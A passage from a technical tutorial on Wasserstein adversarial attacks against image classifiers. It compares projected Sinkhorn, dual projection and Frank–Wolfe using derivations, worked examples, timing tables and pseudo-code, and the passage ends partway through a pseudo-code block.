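The same problem occurs on MNIST digits, which are less unusual images than random noise. Wu and colleagues ran the 2019 attack, with its original γ of 1/1,000, on the first 100 test digits at a radius of 0.5. The attacked images were on average 0.11 away from the clean ones, about a fifth of the budget. PGD with an exact projection reached 0.49 on the same digits when it ignored the pixel range, so there was room for a larger change. Hu and colleagues also observed that the 2019 method often used less than half of its budget.

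Shorter PGD steps make the problem worse. The image settles where the gradient step and the pull of the entropy term cancel, so making the step ten times shorter shifts that point as much as making the entropy weight ten times larger. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Wu and colleagues found that steps of 0.01 or 0.001 barely lowered the classifier's accuracy, because each projection brought the image back toward the centre of the ball. Steps of 0.1 and 1.0 made erratic progress and still ended at a lower loss than exact methods reached. This complicates tuning, since shortening the step is a natural response to erratic progress.

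Skipping the projection for points already inside the ball would still take a lot of computation, because checking whether a point is inside requires solving the linear program. A step that raises some pixels and lowers others also usually changes the total mass, which puts the point outside the ball.

Wong and colleagues replied to part of this by pointing out that the entropy term affects only which allowed image the projection picks. The problem still limits the transport cost, so the result stays inside the true Wasserstein ball. They are right if the iterations have converged, and the MNIST test supports them. When Wu and colleagues computed the exact distances, all 100 attacked digits were within the radius. The entropy term therefore gives no reason to doubt an attack that fools a classifier, though the range of pixel values needs a separate check.

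But an attack can stay inside the ball and still search it poorly. A classifier that withstands projected Sinkhorn at radius 0.5 may have been tested only against changes of around 0.11. Its accuracy under attack is still an upper limit on its true robustness, but a very loose one. The radius at which an attack succeeds can also be misleading. Wong and colleagues raised the radius during each attack until the classifier made a mistake, then recorded the radius they had reached, which may be several times the distance the image had actually moved.

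### Smaller entropy weights and running time

Lowering γ strengthens the attack, but it also requires more iterations and soon causes numerical failure. The next table gives results from Wu and colleagues (2020) for classifiers without Wasserstein training. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images.

| Dataset and radius | γ | Accuracy under attack | Average iterations per projection |
|---|---|---|---|
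| MNIST, 0.3 | 1/1,000 | 78.0% | 85 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1/1,500 | 58.2% | 112 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1/2,000 | numerical failure | – |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 1/3,000 | 85.7% | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 1/10,000 | 65.6% | 79 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 1/20,000 | numerical failure | – |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 1/100,000 | 52.4% | 43 |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 1/200,000 | 38.1% | 71 |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 1/1,000,000 | numerical failure | – |

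On each dataset, accuracy was still falling at the last weight that worked, so these figures don't show how far the attack could have lowered it. The usable range of weights also depends on the radius. On MNIST, γ = 1/1,500 worked up to a radius of 0.3 but failed at 0.4 and 0.5. A weight tuned for one dataset or radius may not work for another.

Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to numerical overflow, meaning numbers too large for the computer's format. One likely source is exp(w_j/γ) in the column update. In a very thin digit with a total mass of 20, a white pixel holds 0.05 of the mass, and at γ = 1/2,000 the exponential is exp(100), or about 3 × 10⁴³, which exceeds the largest single-precision number, about 3 × 10³⁸. An implementation could avoid this overflow by solving t + log t = log a instead of t·exp(t) = a, but the projection would still need more iterations as γ falls.

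Even at its original settings, the method was fast for one projection but slow for a whole attack. On CIFAR-10 with a 5 × 5 window, Wong and colleagues reported 30 to 40 iterations per projection, at about 0.02 seconds per iteration for a batch of 100 images on a Titan X graphics card, or 0.6 to 0.8 seconds to project the batch. If every image needed the full 400 rounds of PGD, the projections for the 10,000 test images would take roughly seven to nine hours. The real time would be shorter because the attack stops once it succeeds. Wong and colleagues also mention that a formulation based on Kantorovich duality could be more efficient when the cost is the plain distance, but they kept the Sinkhorn form so that the method would work with other cost matrices.

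Computing the Lambert W function takes up part of projected Sinkhorn's running time. The function has no closed formula, so the code finds its value for every pixel with Halley's method, an iterative root-finder. Wu and colleagues found that this took 26% of each iteration's running time on MNIST, 28% on CIFAR-10 and 32% on ImageNet, so removing it entirely would speed up an iteration by a factor of about 1.4. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, one iteration of their exact projection was five to seven times faster than one of projected Sinkhorn, so Lambert W probably explains only a small part of the gap. The two sets of timings come from different graphics cards, and which method is faster can depend on the card. On ImageNet, the exact projection was about twice as fast per iteration on one card and slightly slower on the other.

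## Attacking through the transport plan with exact projection and Frank–Wolfe

Projected Sinkhorn searches over images, and its projection step must compute a transport plan for each one. In 2020, Wu and colleagues searched over transport plans instead and computed the attacked image from the plan, which removes the constraint that made the projection hard. They used this approach to build two attacks, one using PGD with an exact projection and the other using Frank–Wolfe, an optimisation method that doesn't need projection.

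### Searching over plans instead of images

The attacker wants the image z with the highest loss L(z) within the absolute budget δ. The column constraint, Σ_i Π_ij = z_j, does nothing except define z, because once we know the plan, the mass arriving at each pixel is the new image. The attacker can therefore drop z as a separate unknown:

maximise L(z(Π)) over Π ≥ 0, where z(Π)_j = Σ_i Π_ij

subject to Σ_j Π_ij = x_i for every i

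and ⟨Π, C⟩ ≤ δ

For example, an attack might move 0.4 from the second pixel of the four-pixel strip (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) to the third. The plan's first row is then (0.5, 0, 0, 0), its second row is (0, 0.1, 0.4, 0), and the other two are all zeros. Summing each column gives the altered strip, (0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0).

Searching over transport plans allows the same images as searching the Wasserstein ball directly. A plan produces an image whose Wasserstein distance from x is at most the plan's cost, so any plan with cost at most δ gives an image in the ball. Conversely, every image in the ball has an optimal plan with cost at most δ. Several plans can produce the same image, which does no harm. Wu and colleagues left out only the upper limit on pixel values, which a separate correction has to restore afterwards.

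Without the column constraint, the budget is the only constraint that links different rows of the plan. Both attacks replace the budget with a penalty on transport, so they can solve each row separately.

The gradient is also easy to obtain. Adding a small amount to Π_ij adds the same amount to pixel j and changes no other pixel, so:

∂L/∂Π_ij = ∂L/∂z_j

The right-hand side doesn't depend on i, so every row of the plan's gradient is a copy of the image gradient. If the image gradient is (0, 1), both rows of the gradient on a two-pixel plan are (0, 1). The attacker needs only one backward pass through the classifier, as in ordinary PGD.

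Wu and colleagues expected that searching a much larger table would not make a high loss harder to find, because summing the columns is equivalent to putting one fixed linear layer in front of the classifier. Consistent with this, both attacks reached a higher loss in their experiments than PGD with projected Sinkhorn did.

### Projecting a plan

A round of PGD now starts from the current plan, takes a gradient step of size η, and projects the result:

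G = Π + η × (gradient on the plan)

minimise ½‖Π′ − G‖_F² over Π′ ≥ 0

subject to Σ_j Π′_ij = x_i for every i, and ⟨Π′, C⟩ ≤ δ

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This projection finds the allowed plan nearest to G, while projected Sinkhorn approximates the allowed image nearest to a stepped image. The two can lead to different images, so "exact" here means only that the method solves its own projection problem accurately, not that PGD finds the highest possible loss.

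A given step size also has a different effect on a plan than on an image. With a 5 × 5 window, up to 25 entries feed into each pixel, and the gradient step changes them all by the same amount. A step of 0.01 can therefore change a column sum by up to 0.25 before the projection restores the row sums.

Wu and colleagues first tried Dykstra's algorithm, a standard method for projecting onto the overlap of two convex sets. One set here contains the plans with nonnegative entries and correct row sums, and the other contains every table that costs at most δ. Projecting onto either set alone is simple. For the budget, the attacker subtracts a multiple of the cost matrix from any plan that costs too much:

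Π − ( (⟨Π, C⟩ − δ) / ‖C‖_F² ) C

Dykstra's algorithm alternates between the two projections. Before each one, it subtracts the change that the last projection onto the same set made. Without this correction, alternating could end at a plan that satisfies both conditions but isn't the nearest one to G.

Dykstra's algorithm converges, but slowly. On a random plan for a 10 × 10 image, Wu found that it took a few hundred iterations before the remaining error began to shrink at a steady rate, and that rate wasn't fast. Each iteration projects all the rows, which is also the main work in one step of the method that replaced it. Since the replacement needs only about 15 steps, there was little reason to keep Dykstra's algorithm.

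### Dual projection

The replacement, dual projection, charges for transport instead of enforcing the budget directly. The price per unit is again the cost multiplier ψ (Wu and colleagues write it as λ, a letter that Wong and colleagues use for 1/γ). For a given ψ, the attacker solves:

g(ψ) = min over Π of ½‖Π − G‖_F² + ψ( ⟨Π, C⟩ − δ )

where Π must still be nonnegative and have the right row sums. Completing the square shows that the best plan is the projection of G − ψC onto the plans with the right row sums. In other words, the attacker lowers each entry of G in proportion to the length of the move and then projects each row separately.

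Projecting a row means finding the nearest row with no negative entries and a sum of x_i, a set that mathematicians call a simplex. Write v_j = G_ij − ψC_ij. The answer has the form

Π_ij = max(v_j − τ_i, 0)

where the attacker chooses the threshold τ_i so that the row sums to x_i. To find it, sort the entries from largest to smallest. For each m, add up the m largest entries, subtract x_i and divide by m. The threshold is the result for the largest m at which the m-th entry is still above it. Sorting n entries takes O(n log n) operations, so all n rows take O(n² log n).

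Adding the same number to every entry of a row raises the threshold by that number and leaves the projected row unchanged. So only differences between the pixels' gradients matter, as we would expect when the attacker can't change the total mass.

The price also has a simple meaning in the first round, when all the mass is still at its original pixel. Writing g_j for the image gradient at pixel j, mass at i can move to j only if

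η(g_j − g_i) > ψ C_ij

so the gain in gradient per pixel of distance has to exceed ψ/η. A higher price rules out more moves and shortens others.

The attacker can find the ψ that maximizes g by bisection. The function g is concave, and its slope at ψ is ⟨Π, C⟩ − δ, the amount by which the transport cost of the plan for that ψ exceeds the budget. If the plan is over budget, the best ψ is larger. If it is under budget, the best ψ is smaller, unless ψ is already zero, in which case zero is best. The attacker keeps an interval that contains the best ψ, tests the midpoint, and discards the half that can't contain it.

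Bisection needs an upper end to start from, and Wu and colleagues proved that

0 ≤ ψ* ≤ ( 2 max|G_ij| + max x_i ) / ( smallest C_ij with i ≠ j )

where ψ* is the right price. The proof rests on a property of the row projection. If one entry of a row exceeds every other entry by at least the row's mass, the projection puts all the mass there. Above the bound, the entry for staying in place exceeds all the others by that much in every row. All the mass then stays put, the plan costs nothing, and the price must be too high.

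The whole projection is short:

```
input: clean image x, stepped plan G, cost matrix C, budget δ

low  = 0
high = (2 · max|G_ij| + max x_i) / (smallest C_ij with i ≠ j)

repeat:
    ψ = (low + high) / 2
    for every row i:
        Π_i = nearest row to (G_i − ψ C_i)
              with entries ≥ 0 and sum x_i
    cost = Σ_ij Π_ij C_ij
    if cost > δ:  low  = ψ
    else:         high = ψ
until high − low ≤ 0.0001 or |cost − δ| ≤ 0.0001

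return the plan for ψ = high
```

The last line returns the plan at the upper end of the interval, as the paper's appendix advises, because that plan is always within budget. The pseudo-code in the main text returns the last plan it tested, which may be slightly over budget.

### Two pixels by bisection

The clean image is again x = (1, 0), with the two pixels one unit apart and a budget of δ = 0.2. The image gradient is (0, 1) and the step size is 0.8, which is much larger than an attacker would normally use but keeps the numbers readable. The first row of the plan starts at (1, 0), with all the mass in place, and the gradient step changes it to (1, 0.8). The second row has no mass, so it projects to (0, 0) for any value of the multiplier on the transport cost.

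At ψ = 0, the two entries of the first row sum to 1.8, which is 0.8 too much. Subtracting the threshold of 0.4 from each entry projects the row to (0.6, 0.4). This plan moves 0.4 of the mass by one pixel, twice what the budget allows, so ψ must be positive.

The largest entry of G and the largest pixel are both 1, so the upper bound is (2 + 1)/1 = 3. Bisection from [0, 3] proceeds as follows.

| Step | ψ tested | Projected row | Transport cost | Interval left |
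|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | (1, 0) | 0 | [0, 1.5] |
| 2 | 0.75 | (0.975, 0.025) | 0.025 | [0, 0.75] |
| 3 | 0.375 | (0.7875, 0.2125) | 0.2125 | [0.375, 0.75] |
| 4 | 0.5625 | (0.881, 0.119) | 0.119 | [0.375, 0.5625] |
| 5 | 0.46875 | (0.834, 0.166) | 0.166 | [0.375, 0.46875] |

The search converges to ψ = 0.4, which we can check directly. For any ψ up to 0.8, the row is (0.6 + ψ/2, 0.4 − ψ/2). Setting the second entry to 0.2 gives ψ = 0.4 and the row (0.8, 0.2). The attacked image is therefore (0.8, 0.2), which is on the edge of the ball.

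With the stopping rule above, the search ends at step 11. The last multiplier tested is about 0.3999, and its plan has a transport cost of 0.20005, slightly over budget. The upper end of the interval is about 0.4014, and its plan, (0.8007, 0.1993), is within budget. The tolerance of 0.0001 is negligible on a real image, since a typical CIFAR-10 image at ε = 0.005 has a budget of about 7.2, or 72,000 times the tolerance.

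If the gradient step had changed nothing, G would still be the starting plan, and its first row would project to (1, 0) for every value of the dual variable. Dual projection therefore leaves the image unchanged in this case, whereas projected Sinkhorn moved 10.6% of the mass at γ = 0.1.

### Why the search takes 15 steps

Wu and colleagues divide the gradient by its largest absolute entry before each step. The entries of the normalised gradient and the plan are therefore at most 1, so the entries of G are at most 1 + η. With distances in pixels, the smallest transport cost between different pixels is 1. At their MNIST step size of η = 0.1, the upper bound on ψ is at most 3.2, and they report that it was often between 2 and 3 in practice.

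Halving an interval of 3.2 fifteen times leaves just under 0.0001, the tolerance. Any starting interval between about 1.64 and 3.28 takes exactly 15 halvings to get below that tolerance, which probably explains why the reported average is 15 steps for every dataset and radius.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so a larger image requires more computation per step but not more steps. The bound depends on the cost matrix only through the smallest cost of moving mass to another pixel. Using squared distances therefore gives the same starting interval, since a one-pixel move still has cost 1. The method requires only that staying in place has zero cost and every other move has positive cost.

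### The Frank–Wolfe attack

Frank–Wolfe dates from 1956. Each round replaces the loss by its linear approximation at the current plan, finds the allowed plan that is best for this approximation, and moves part of the way toward it. Written as a minimisation, round t is:

H_ij = −∂L/∂z_j

Π̂ = the allowed plan that minimises ⟨Π, H⟩

Π ← (1 − η_t) Π + η_t Π̂, with η_t = 2/(t + 1)

H scores each destination, and a low score means that sending mass there raises the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead uses the gradient of the loss for the chosen label, without the minus sign.

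The method never has to project because the allowed plans form a convex set. Both Π and Π̂ have the right row sums and a transport cost of at most δ, so any weighted average of them does too. The step size η is 1 in the first round, so Π̂ completely replaces the starting plan. η then falls to 2/3, 1/2 and so on, reaching about 0.05 by round 40. The final plan is an average of the Π̂ from every round, weighted in proportion to round number.

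The attacker doesn't have to tune a step size, but can't quickly reverse a bad start. Suppose the first round takes the two-pixel image to (0.8, 0.2), and the best move under the second round's gradient is to leave all the mass in place. The update gives one third of (0.8, 0.2) plus two thirds of (1, 0), or about (0.933, 0.067), so some of the first move remains.

The hard part of each round is finding Π̂, which means solving a linear program:

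minimise ⟨Π, H⟩ over Π ≥ 0

subject to Σ_j Π_ij = x_i for every i, and ⟨Π, C⟩ ≤ δ

General solvers are too slow for full-size images, so Wu and colleagues again replaced the budget with a price. The dual problem is:

maximise over ψ ≥ 0: −ψδ + Σ_i x_i min_j ( H_ij + ψ C_ij )

For a given ψ, the attacker takes each destination's score, adds ψ times its distance from pixel i, and sends all the mass at pixel i to the destination with the lowest total. Mass leaves pixel i only if moving it to some other pixel yields a gradient gain of more than ψ per pixel of distance. Dual projection compares moves by the same ratio in its first round, but it usually moves only part of a pixel's mass, while the linear program moves all of it unless there is a tie.

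The optimal Lagrange multiplier is again at most 2 max|H_ij| divided by the smallest cost of a move. The function being maximised is piecewise linear, so it has no slope at its corners. Bisection still finds the optimal multiplier, but that multiplier doesn't always give the attacker a usable transport plan.

### When the price doesn't determine the plan

In the earlier example with x = (1, 0) and δ = 0.2, suppose the first row of scores is (0, −1). Moving mass to the second pixel lowers the total score, so the attacker should move as much as the budget allows. The best first row of the transport plan is therefore (0.8, 0.2).

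The dual function −0.2ψ + min(0, ψ − 1) rises until ψ = 1 and falls afterwards, so its maximum is at ψ = 1. There, keeping the mass in place has a total score of 0, and moving it has a score of −1 plus a penalty of 1, which is also 0. Every row of the form (1 − m, m) therefore has the same total score, including (1, 0), which gains nothing, and (0, 1), which uses five times the budget.

Changing the Lagrange multiplier slightly doesn't help. Just below 1, it is optimal to move everything, and just above 1, it is optimal to move nothing. (0.8, 0.2) is not the unique optimum for any multiplier, even though bisection can find the right multiplier to any accuracy.

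Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a similar example in which the budget is 0.5 and the scores are (1, −1). The optimal multiplier on the budget constraint is 2, at which all rows of the form (α, 1 − α) tie. They call α = 0 suboptimal and α = 1 infeasible, but the labels are swapped. At α = 1, all the mass stays in place, which is within the budget but gains nothing. At α = 0, all of it moves, which uses twice the budget. The mistake, which Wu's thesis repeats, doesn't affect the argument, but anyone who tests an implementation on this example will get answers that contradict the text.

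In the same example, if a tiny rounding error changes the tied totals from (1, 1) to (1 + ξ, 1 − ξ), the second choice wins outright and the attacker moves all the mass. The resulting image is outside the ball, however small the error.

### Breaking the tie with a small entropy term

To get a unique plan, Wu and colleagues add an entropy term to the linear program:

minimise ⟨Π, H⟩ + γ Σ_ij Π_ij log Π_ij

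with the same constraints as before. For any price, the best plan is now:

Π_ij = x_i · exp( −(H_ij + ψC_ij)/γ ) / Σ_k exp( −(H_ik + ψC_ik)/γ )

The attacker now divides the mass at each pixel among all destinations instead of sending it to one, with exponentially less going to destinations with a higher total score. Since the plan changes smoothly with ψ, some value of ψ now gives a transport cost of exactly δ.

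In the two-pixel example with γ = 0.001, the ratio of mass moved to mass kept is exp((1 − ψ)/0.001). The attacker wants a ratio of 0.2/0.8, so ψ must be about 1.001386.

| ψ | Row without the entropy term | Row with γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | (0, 1) | (0.269, 0.731) |
| 1 | any split | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 1.001386 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| 1.005 | (1, 0) | (0.993, 0.007) |

Bisection works as in dual projection, with two changes. The formula above replaces the row projection, and the upper bound becomes:

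( 2 max|H_ij| + γ log( (1/δ) Σ_ij x_i C_ij ) ) / ( smallest C_ij with i ≠ j )

or zero if the numerator is negative. The extra term is tiny. For a 5 × 5 window and ε = 0.005, it adds about 0.009 at γ = 0.001, so the interval is barely wider than 2 and the search again takes 15 steps.

The plan changes steeply near the optimal ψ, which makes faster methods unreliable. Wu and colleagues tried Newton's method, since the smoothed dual has a simple second derivative, but found that it sometimes failed to converge. They suspected that it overshoots because the smoothed function is still nearly piecewise linear. The two-pixel example supports this explanation. Starting from ψ = 0.99, very close to the optimum, a Newton step divides a slope of 0.8 by a curvature of about 0.045 and lands near 18.6, far above the upper bound of 2.

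The steepness also limits how small γ should be. In this example, with γ = 0.001 and a final interval of 0.0001, the plan at the upper end could move as little as 0.184 instead of 0.2. With γ = 0.0001 and the same interval, it could move as little as 0.084, leaving more than half of the budget unused. A smaller γ therefore needs a tighter stopping rule.

The attacker can also break the tie by requiring the plan to use the whole transport budget, as the best plan does whenever the budget's multiplier is positive. Wu and colleagues mention this but point out that in larger problems it means solving a system of equations, which suits graphics cards poorly and still suffers from rounding errors. Averaging the plans at the two ends of the search interval might avoid both difficulties. In the example, 80% of (1, 0) plus 20% of (0, 1) gives (0.8, 0.2) without an entropy term. In general, the attacker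 can choose the weights so that the average uses exactly the budget δ, and its score then falls short of the best possible by at most δ times the interval's width. Wu and colleagues don't report trying this, so we can't tell whether it would be faster or stronger in practice.

### Why this entropy term does less damage

The entropy term in projected Sinkhorn can outweigh the squared distance it is added to, because that distance can be almost zero. The Frank–Wolfe attack avoids this by normalising the gradient, which keeps every score between −1 and 1, so an entropy weight of γ = 0.001 is always small compared with the largest score.

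At γ = 0.001, a destination whose total score is 0.01 worse than another's receives e^(−10), or about 0.00005, times as much mass. Aimless exchanges between neighbouring pixels also disappear as long as the transport penalty ψ is well above γ. At ψ = 0.05, for example, a one-pixel move that gains nothing has a weight of e^(−50) relative to staying in place. Setting γ = 10 brought back the outlines of objects. At that value, score differences of at most 2 change a destination's weight by a factor of at most e^(0.2), or 1.22, so the gradient has little influence on where the mass goes.

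Lowering γ also doesn't slow this attack the way it slows projected Sinkhorn. The number of bisection steps depends on the starting interval and the tolerance, and γ hardly changes the interval. The code avoids overflow by subtracting the largest exponent in each row before computing the exponentials. Wu and colleagues used γ = 0.001 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The error shrinks exponentially as 1/γ grows, just as it does for the plain Wasserstein distance. Wu and colleagues contrast this with the quadratic problem behind projected Sinkhorn, which is less well studied.

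To check both methods, they used the two random vectors on which projected Sinkhorn had been inaccurate. They replaced the classifier's loss with the squared distance between the plan's column sums and the vector to be projected, so that the best plan gives the nearest allowed image. PGD with dual projection (step size 0.05) and Frank–Wolfe (γ = 0.001) both matched the exact distances to three decimal places. This problem is convex, so both methods should find the best answer if they run long enough. With a classifier's loss, which isn't convex, PGD is only certain to approach a point where small changes to the plan no longer help.

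### Cost per step and measured speed

Local transport speeds up both methods. The code stores the plan as a table with one row per pixel and k² columns, one for each position in the window, and leaves some entries unused near the edges of the image. A graphics card can then sort or normalise all the rows at once. The plan's column sums are more awkward to compute in this layout, but neither bisection needs them, so the attacker computes them only before running the classifier.

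The table compares the two methods with projected Sinkhorn. Wu and colleagues (2020) measured the times, which are per iteration and relative to dual projection.

| | Projected Sinkhorn | Dual projection | Frank–Wolfe subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per iteration, full plan | O(n²) | O(n² log n) | O(n²) |
| Operations per iteration, k × k window | O(nk²) | O(nk² log k) | O(nk²) |
| Exact? | No, but the result stays in the ball | Yes, up to the tolerance | No, because of a small entropy term |
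| Iterations to solve | 33 to 116 | About 15 | About 15 |
| Time per iteration, MNIST and CIFAR-10 (P100 card) | 5 to 7 | 1 | About 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Time per iteration, ImageNet (P100 card) | About 2 | 1 | About 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Time per iteration, ImageNet (RTX 2080 Ti card) | Slightly below 1 | 1 | Below 0.5 |

Projected Sinkhorn was slower per iteration than dual projection on most of the tests, even though its operation count is lower because it doesn't sort. The counts leave out constant factors, and with a 5 × 5 window each row has only 25 numbers to sort, so the logarithmic factor from sorting hardly matters.

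The total time for a projection is the time per iteration multiplied by the number of iterations. On CIFAR-10, projected Sinkhorn took 33 iterations at its original entropy weight and dual projection took 15, so dual projection should be roughly 11 to 15 times faster on the P100. At the smaller weight of 1/10,000, which made the 2019 attack stronger, projected Sinkhorn took 79 iterations, and the speedup rises to between 26 and 37 times. On ImageNet, at a weight of 1/100,000, the speedup is about 6 times.

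Despite the reversal on the RTX 2080 Ti, dual projection should still finish before projected Sinkhorn on ImageNet, because projected Sinkhorn needed about 43 iterations per projection, nearly three times as many. The Frank–Wolfe subproblem was at least twice as fast per iteration as projected Sinkhorn on both cards, and both new methods remained faster on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

These ratios cover only the projection or the linear subproblem. Every attack also runs the classifier forwards and backwards once per round, which takes the same time for all three, so the speed-up for a complete attack is smaller. All the timings come from the group that designed the two faster methods.

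### Choosing a method

PGD with dual projection is the best of the three attacks for a final measurement of a classifier's robustness. It was usually slightly stronger than Frank–Wolfe in the 2020 experiments. Wu and colleagues suggest this is partly because dual projection has no entropy error and partly because they didn't tune the Frank–Wolfe schedule.

On the same 100 MNIST digits, PGD with exact projection reached an average distance of 0.49, while Frank–Wolfe reached only 0.43. Averaging plans from different rounds may explain some of this difference. If one plan moves mass to the right and a later one moves mass to the left, both moves count as transport in the averaged plan, even though they partly cancel out in the image.

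PGD's step size needs some tuning. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a step size of 0.01 gave the highest loss, while the attack progressed very slowly with 0.001 and the loss fluctuated with 0.1 or 1. On MNIST, Wu and colleagues used 0.1. With a well-chosen step size, PGD needed about as many rounds as Frank–Wolfe or slightly fewer, so an evaluator should try several step sizes before concluding that a classifier withstands the attack.

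Frank–Wolfe suits adversarial training and other work that requires many attacks, as well as first tests on an unfamiliar classifier. It progresses quickly in the early rounds, its subproblem takes a third to a half as long as a dual projection, and the same schedule and entropy weight worked on all three datasets. Wu and colleagues used it to train their own classifiers for these reasons.

If time allows, it makes sense to run both attacks, since they may fail on different images, and count an image as correctly classified only if neither succeeds. Projected Sinkhorn is still useful for reproducing the 2019 results or checking a new implementation against them, but a classifier tested only with that attack needs a new test.

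Neither of the newer attacks caps pixels at full brightness. Every row of the plan has the same gradient, so the attacker has reason to send mass from many neighbouring pixels to the same bright spot. A brightness limit on each pixel would couple the rows again and require a separate Lagrange multiplier for each pixel, so searching over a single multiplier would no longer be enough.

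## Checking that an attacked image is within the rules

The dual projection and Frank–Wolfe attacks do not prevent a pixel from rising above full brightness. Lp attacks usually handle this by clipping, which sets values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. In a Wasserstein attack, clipping removes mass and can push the image outside the ball.

### Why clipping fails

An Lp attacker can safely clip pixel values to the range 0 to 1. Every clean pixel already lies in that range, so clipping never moves an altered pixel further from its clean value, and no Lp distance grows.

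Transport distances are different because clipping can change an image's total mass. Take a strip of five pixels, (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), with a total mass of 2 and a radius of 0.1, so the absolute budget is 0.2. The attacker moves 0.2 from the second pixel to the first and gets (1.2, 0.3, 0, 0, 0.5), which uses the whole budget. Clipping the first pixel to 1 gives (1, 0.3, 0, 0, 0.5) and reduces the total mass to 1.8.

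The clipped strip breaks the equal-mass rule, and Wu points out that the distance between images of unequal mass is undefined. We can still compute a distance by scaling both strips to sum to 1, as Hu and colleagues do. The clean strip becomes (0.5, 0.25, 0, 0, 0.25) and the clipped one roughly (0.556, 0.167, 0, 0, 0.278). Turning the clean strip into the clipped one means moving 0.056 of mass one step left and 0.028 three steps right, for a total distance of 0.139, which puts the clipped image 39% over budget.

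The excess comes from the rescaling, which in effect spreads the deleted mass over all the bright pixels in proportion to their brightness, regardless of distance. If the last bright pixel were at position ten instead of five, the distance would be 0.278, nearly three times the radius. Scaling the clipped strip back up to a total of 2 doesn't help either, because the first pixel then rises to 1.11, which is out of range again.

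Wu and colleagues note that the 2019 code clips anyway. This had little effect at the time because the attack used so little of its budget that clipped images rarely left the ball. Stronger attacks end near the boundary, so clipping can push their images outside the ball. When Hu and colleagues (2020) combined their stronger attack with the original projection and clipping, the images exceeded the budget by 50% on average and by more than 200% in some cases. They don't give the dataset or radius for these figures, so we can't tell how common the worst cases were.

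Wu and colleagues measured how far 100 MNIST digits, attacked at a radius of 0.5, went past the pixel limit before any clipping. The distances in the table are averages, and the other two columns give the largest value in the batch.

| Attack (2020 measurements) | Average distance | Brightest pixel | Mass above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with projected Sinkhorn | 0.110 | 1.47 | 3.6% |
| PGD with dual projection | 0.493 | 4.12 | 15.8% |
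| The same, after correction | 0.445 | 1.00003 | below 0.0001% |
| Frank–Wolfe | 0.428 | 3.96 | 10.4% |
| The same, after correction | 0.399 | 1.00002 | below 0.0001% |

In the worst case, dual projection made one pixel more than four times as bright as white, and clipping would have removed nearly a sixth of a digit's mass. No camera or screen could produce such an image, so a classifier's mistake on it doesn't count under the threat model.

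### Constrained Sinkhorn

Hu and colleagues build the upper limit on pixel values into the projection. They scale the clean image to sum to 1 and require each pixel of the projected image z to satisfy z_j ≤ r, where r is 1 divided by the clean image's total mass before scaling.

The paper's main text sets the cap at r = 1/‖w‖₁, where w is the image after the gradient step, but it multiplies the result by the clean image's mass, ‖x‖₁. If a step lowers the total mass from 100 to 95, a pixel can reach 100/95, or about 1.05, rather than 1, so an implementation should use r = 1/‖x‖₁.

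The new constraint adds a multiplier φ_j ≥ 0 for every pixel. Keeping the earlier notation, with s_j = Σ_i u_i K_ij, the conditions for the best solution are:

z_j = w_j − γ(β_j + φ_j)

s_j exp(β_j) = z_j

φ_j = 0 or z_j = r

The last condition allows a positive multiplier only at a pixel that has reached the cap. This leaves two cases, which the paper's appendix solves separately.

If the cap is inactive, φ_j is zero and the column update is the same as in plain projected Sinkhorn:

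β_j = w_j/γ − W( (s_j/γ) · exp(w_j/γ) )

If the cap is active, z_j equals r, so s_j exp(β_j) = r. This needs no Lambert function:

β_j = log r − log s_j

φ_j = (w_j − r)/γ − β_j

The sign of φ_j, computed from the active case, determines which case applies. If φ_j is zero or positive, the cap is active. If it is negative, the cap is inactive, so φ_j is zero and the Lambert formula gives β_j. Because s_j exp(β_j) + γβ_j grows with β_j, the right β_j is always the smaller of the two candidates, a shortcut the paper doesn't mention.

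Within a single column update, this produces the same pixel values as clipping. But a capped pixel has a smaller β_j, so it attracts less mass in the next row update, which sends the rest to other pixels. Suppose the clean image is (0.5, 0.5), the cap is 0.6, the radius is 0.2, and a gradient step has produced (0.3, 0.7). Clipping gives (0.3, 0.6) and loses a tenth of the mass. With a small entropy weight, constrained Sinkhorn converges to (0.4, 0.6) and keeps all the mass.

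The printed pseudo-code doesn't implement this choice. It computes both candidates, sets φ_j to the larger of zero and (w_j − r)/γ − β_j, and then selects the active-case formula wherever φ_j is below zero. But φ_j is never negative at that point, because the previous line replaces negative values with zero. Removing that replacement wouldn't fix the code, because a negative φ_j means the cap is inactive, so the test would select the wrong formula.

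The remaining loop updates β_j with φ_j fixed and then φ_j with β_j fixed, as in the paper's main text. It should reach the same answer, since each update increases the same concave function. It probably isn't much slower, because with the other multipliers held fixed, each round multiplies the remaining error in β_j by about γ/(γ + r) at a capped pixel. For a digit with a total mass of 100 and γ = 1/1,000, this leaves about 9% of the error after each round. The code that Hu, Swaminathan and colleagues released in 2020 as *improved wasserstein* builds on the 2019 code, and anyone using it should check which version of the update it runs.

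The cap makes each projection slower to converge. When Hu and colleagues ran the 2019 attack on a standard MNIST classifier, it took 34 minutes with its original projection and 78 minutes with the constrained one. Starting each projection from the multipliers of the previous PGD round cut the time to 38 minutes. With the cap, the average radius needed to fool the classifier rose only from 0.443 to 0.460, so exceeding the limit had helped the 2019 attack very little. Constrained Sinkhorn still has the entropy term, though, which pulls the projected image toward the centre of the ball.

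### Capacity-constrained projection

Wu and colleagues instead correct the transport plan once, after the attack has finished. Their correction finds the valid plan nearest to the attack's final plan G:

minimise ½‖Π − G‖_F² over Π ≥ 0

subject to Σ_j Π_ij = x_i for every i

and Σ_i Π_ij ≤ 1 for every j

and ⟨Π, C⟩ ≤ δ

The image is unscaled here, so the cap is 1. As in dual projection, a cost multiplier ψ penalizes distance. A second set of multipliers, μ_j ≥ 0, penalizes all the mass that ends up at pixel j, including mass that never left it. With ψ and μ fixed, each row can again be solved separately, and the solution is the nearest valid row to G_i − ψC_i − μ.

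The algorithm alternates between the two kinds of charge:

```
input: clean image x, final plan G, cost matrix C, budget δ

μ_j = 0 for every j

repeat a few hundred times:
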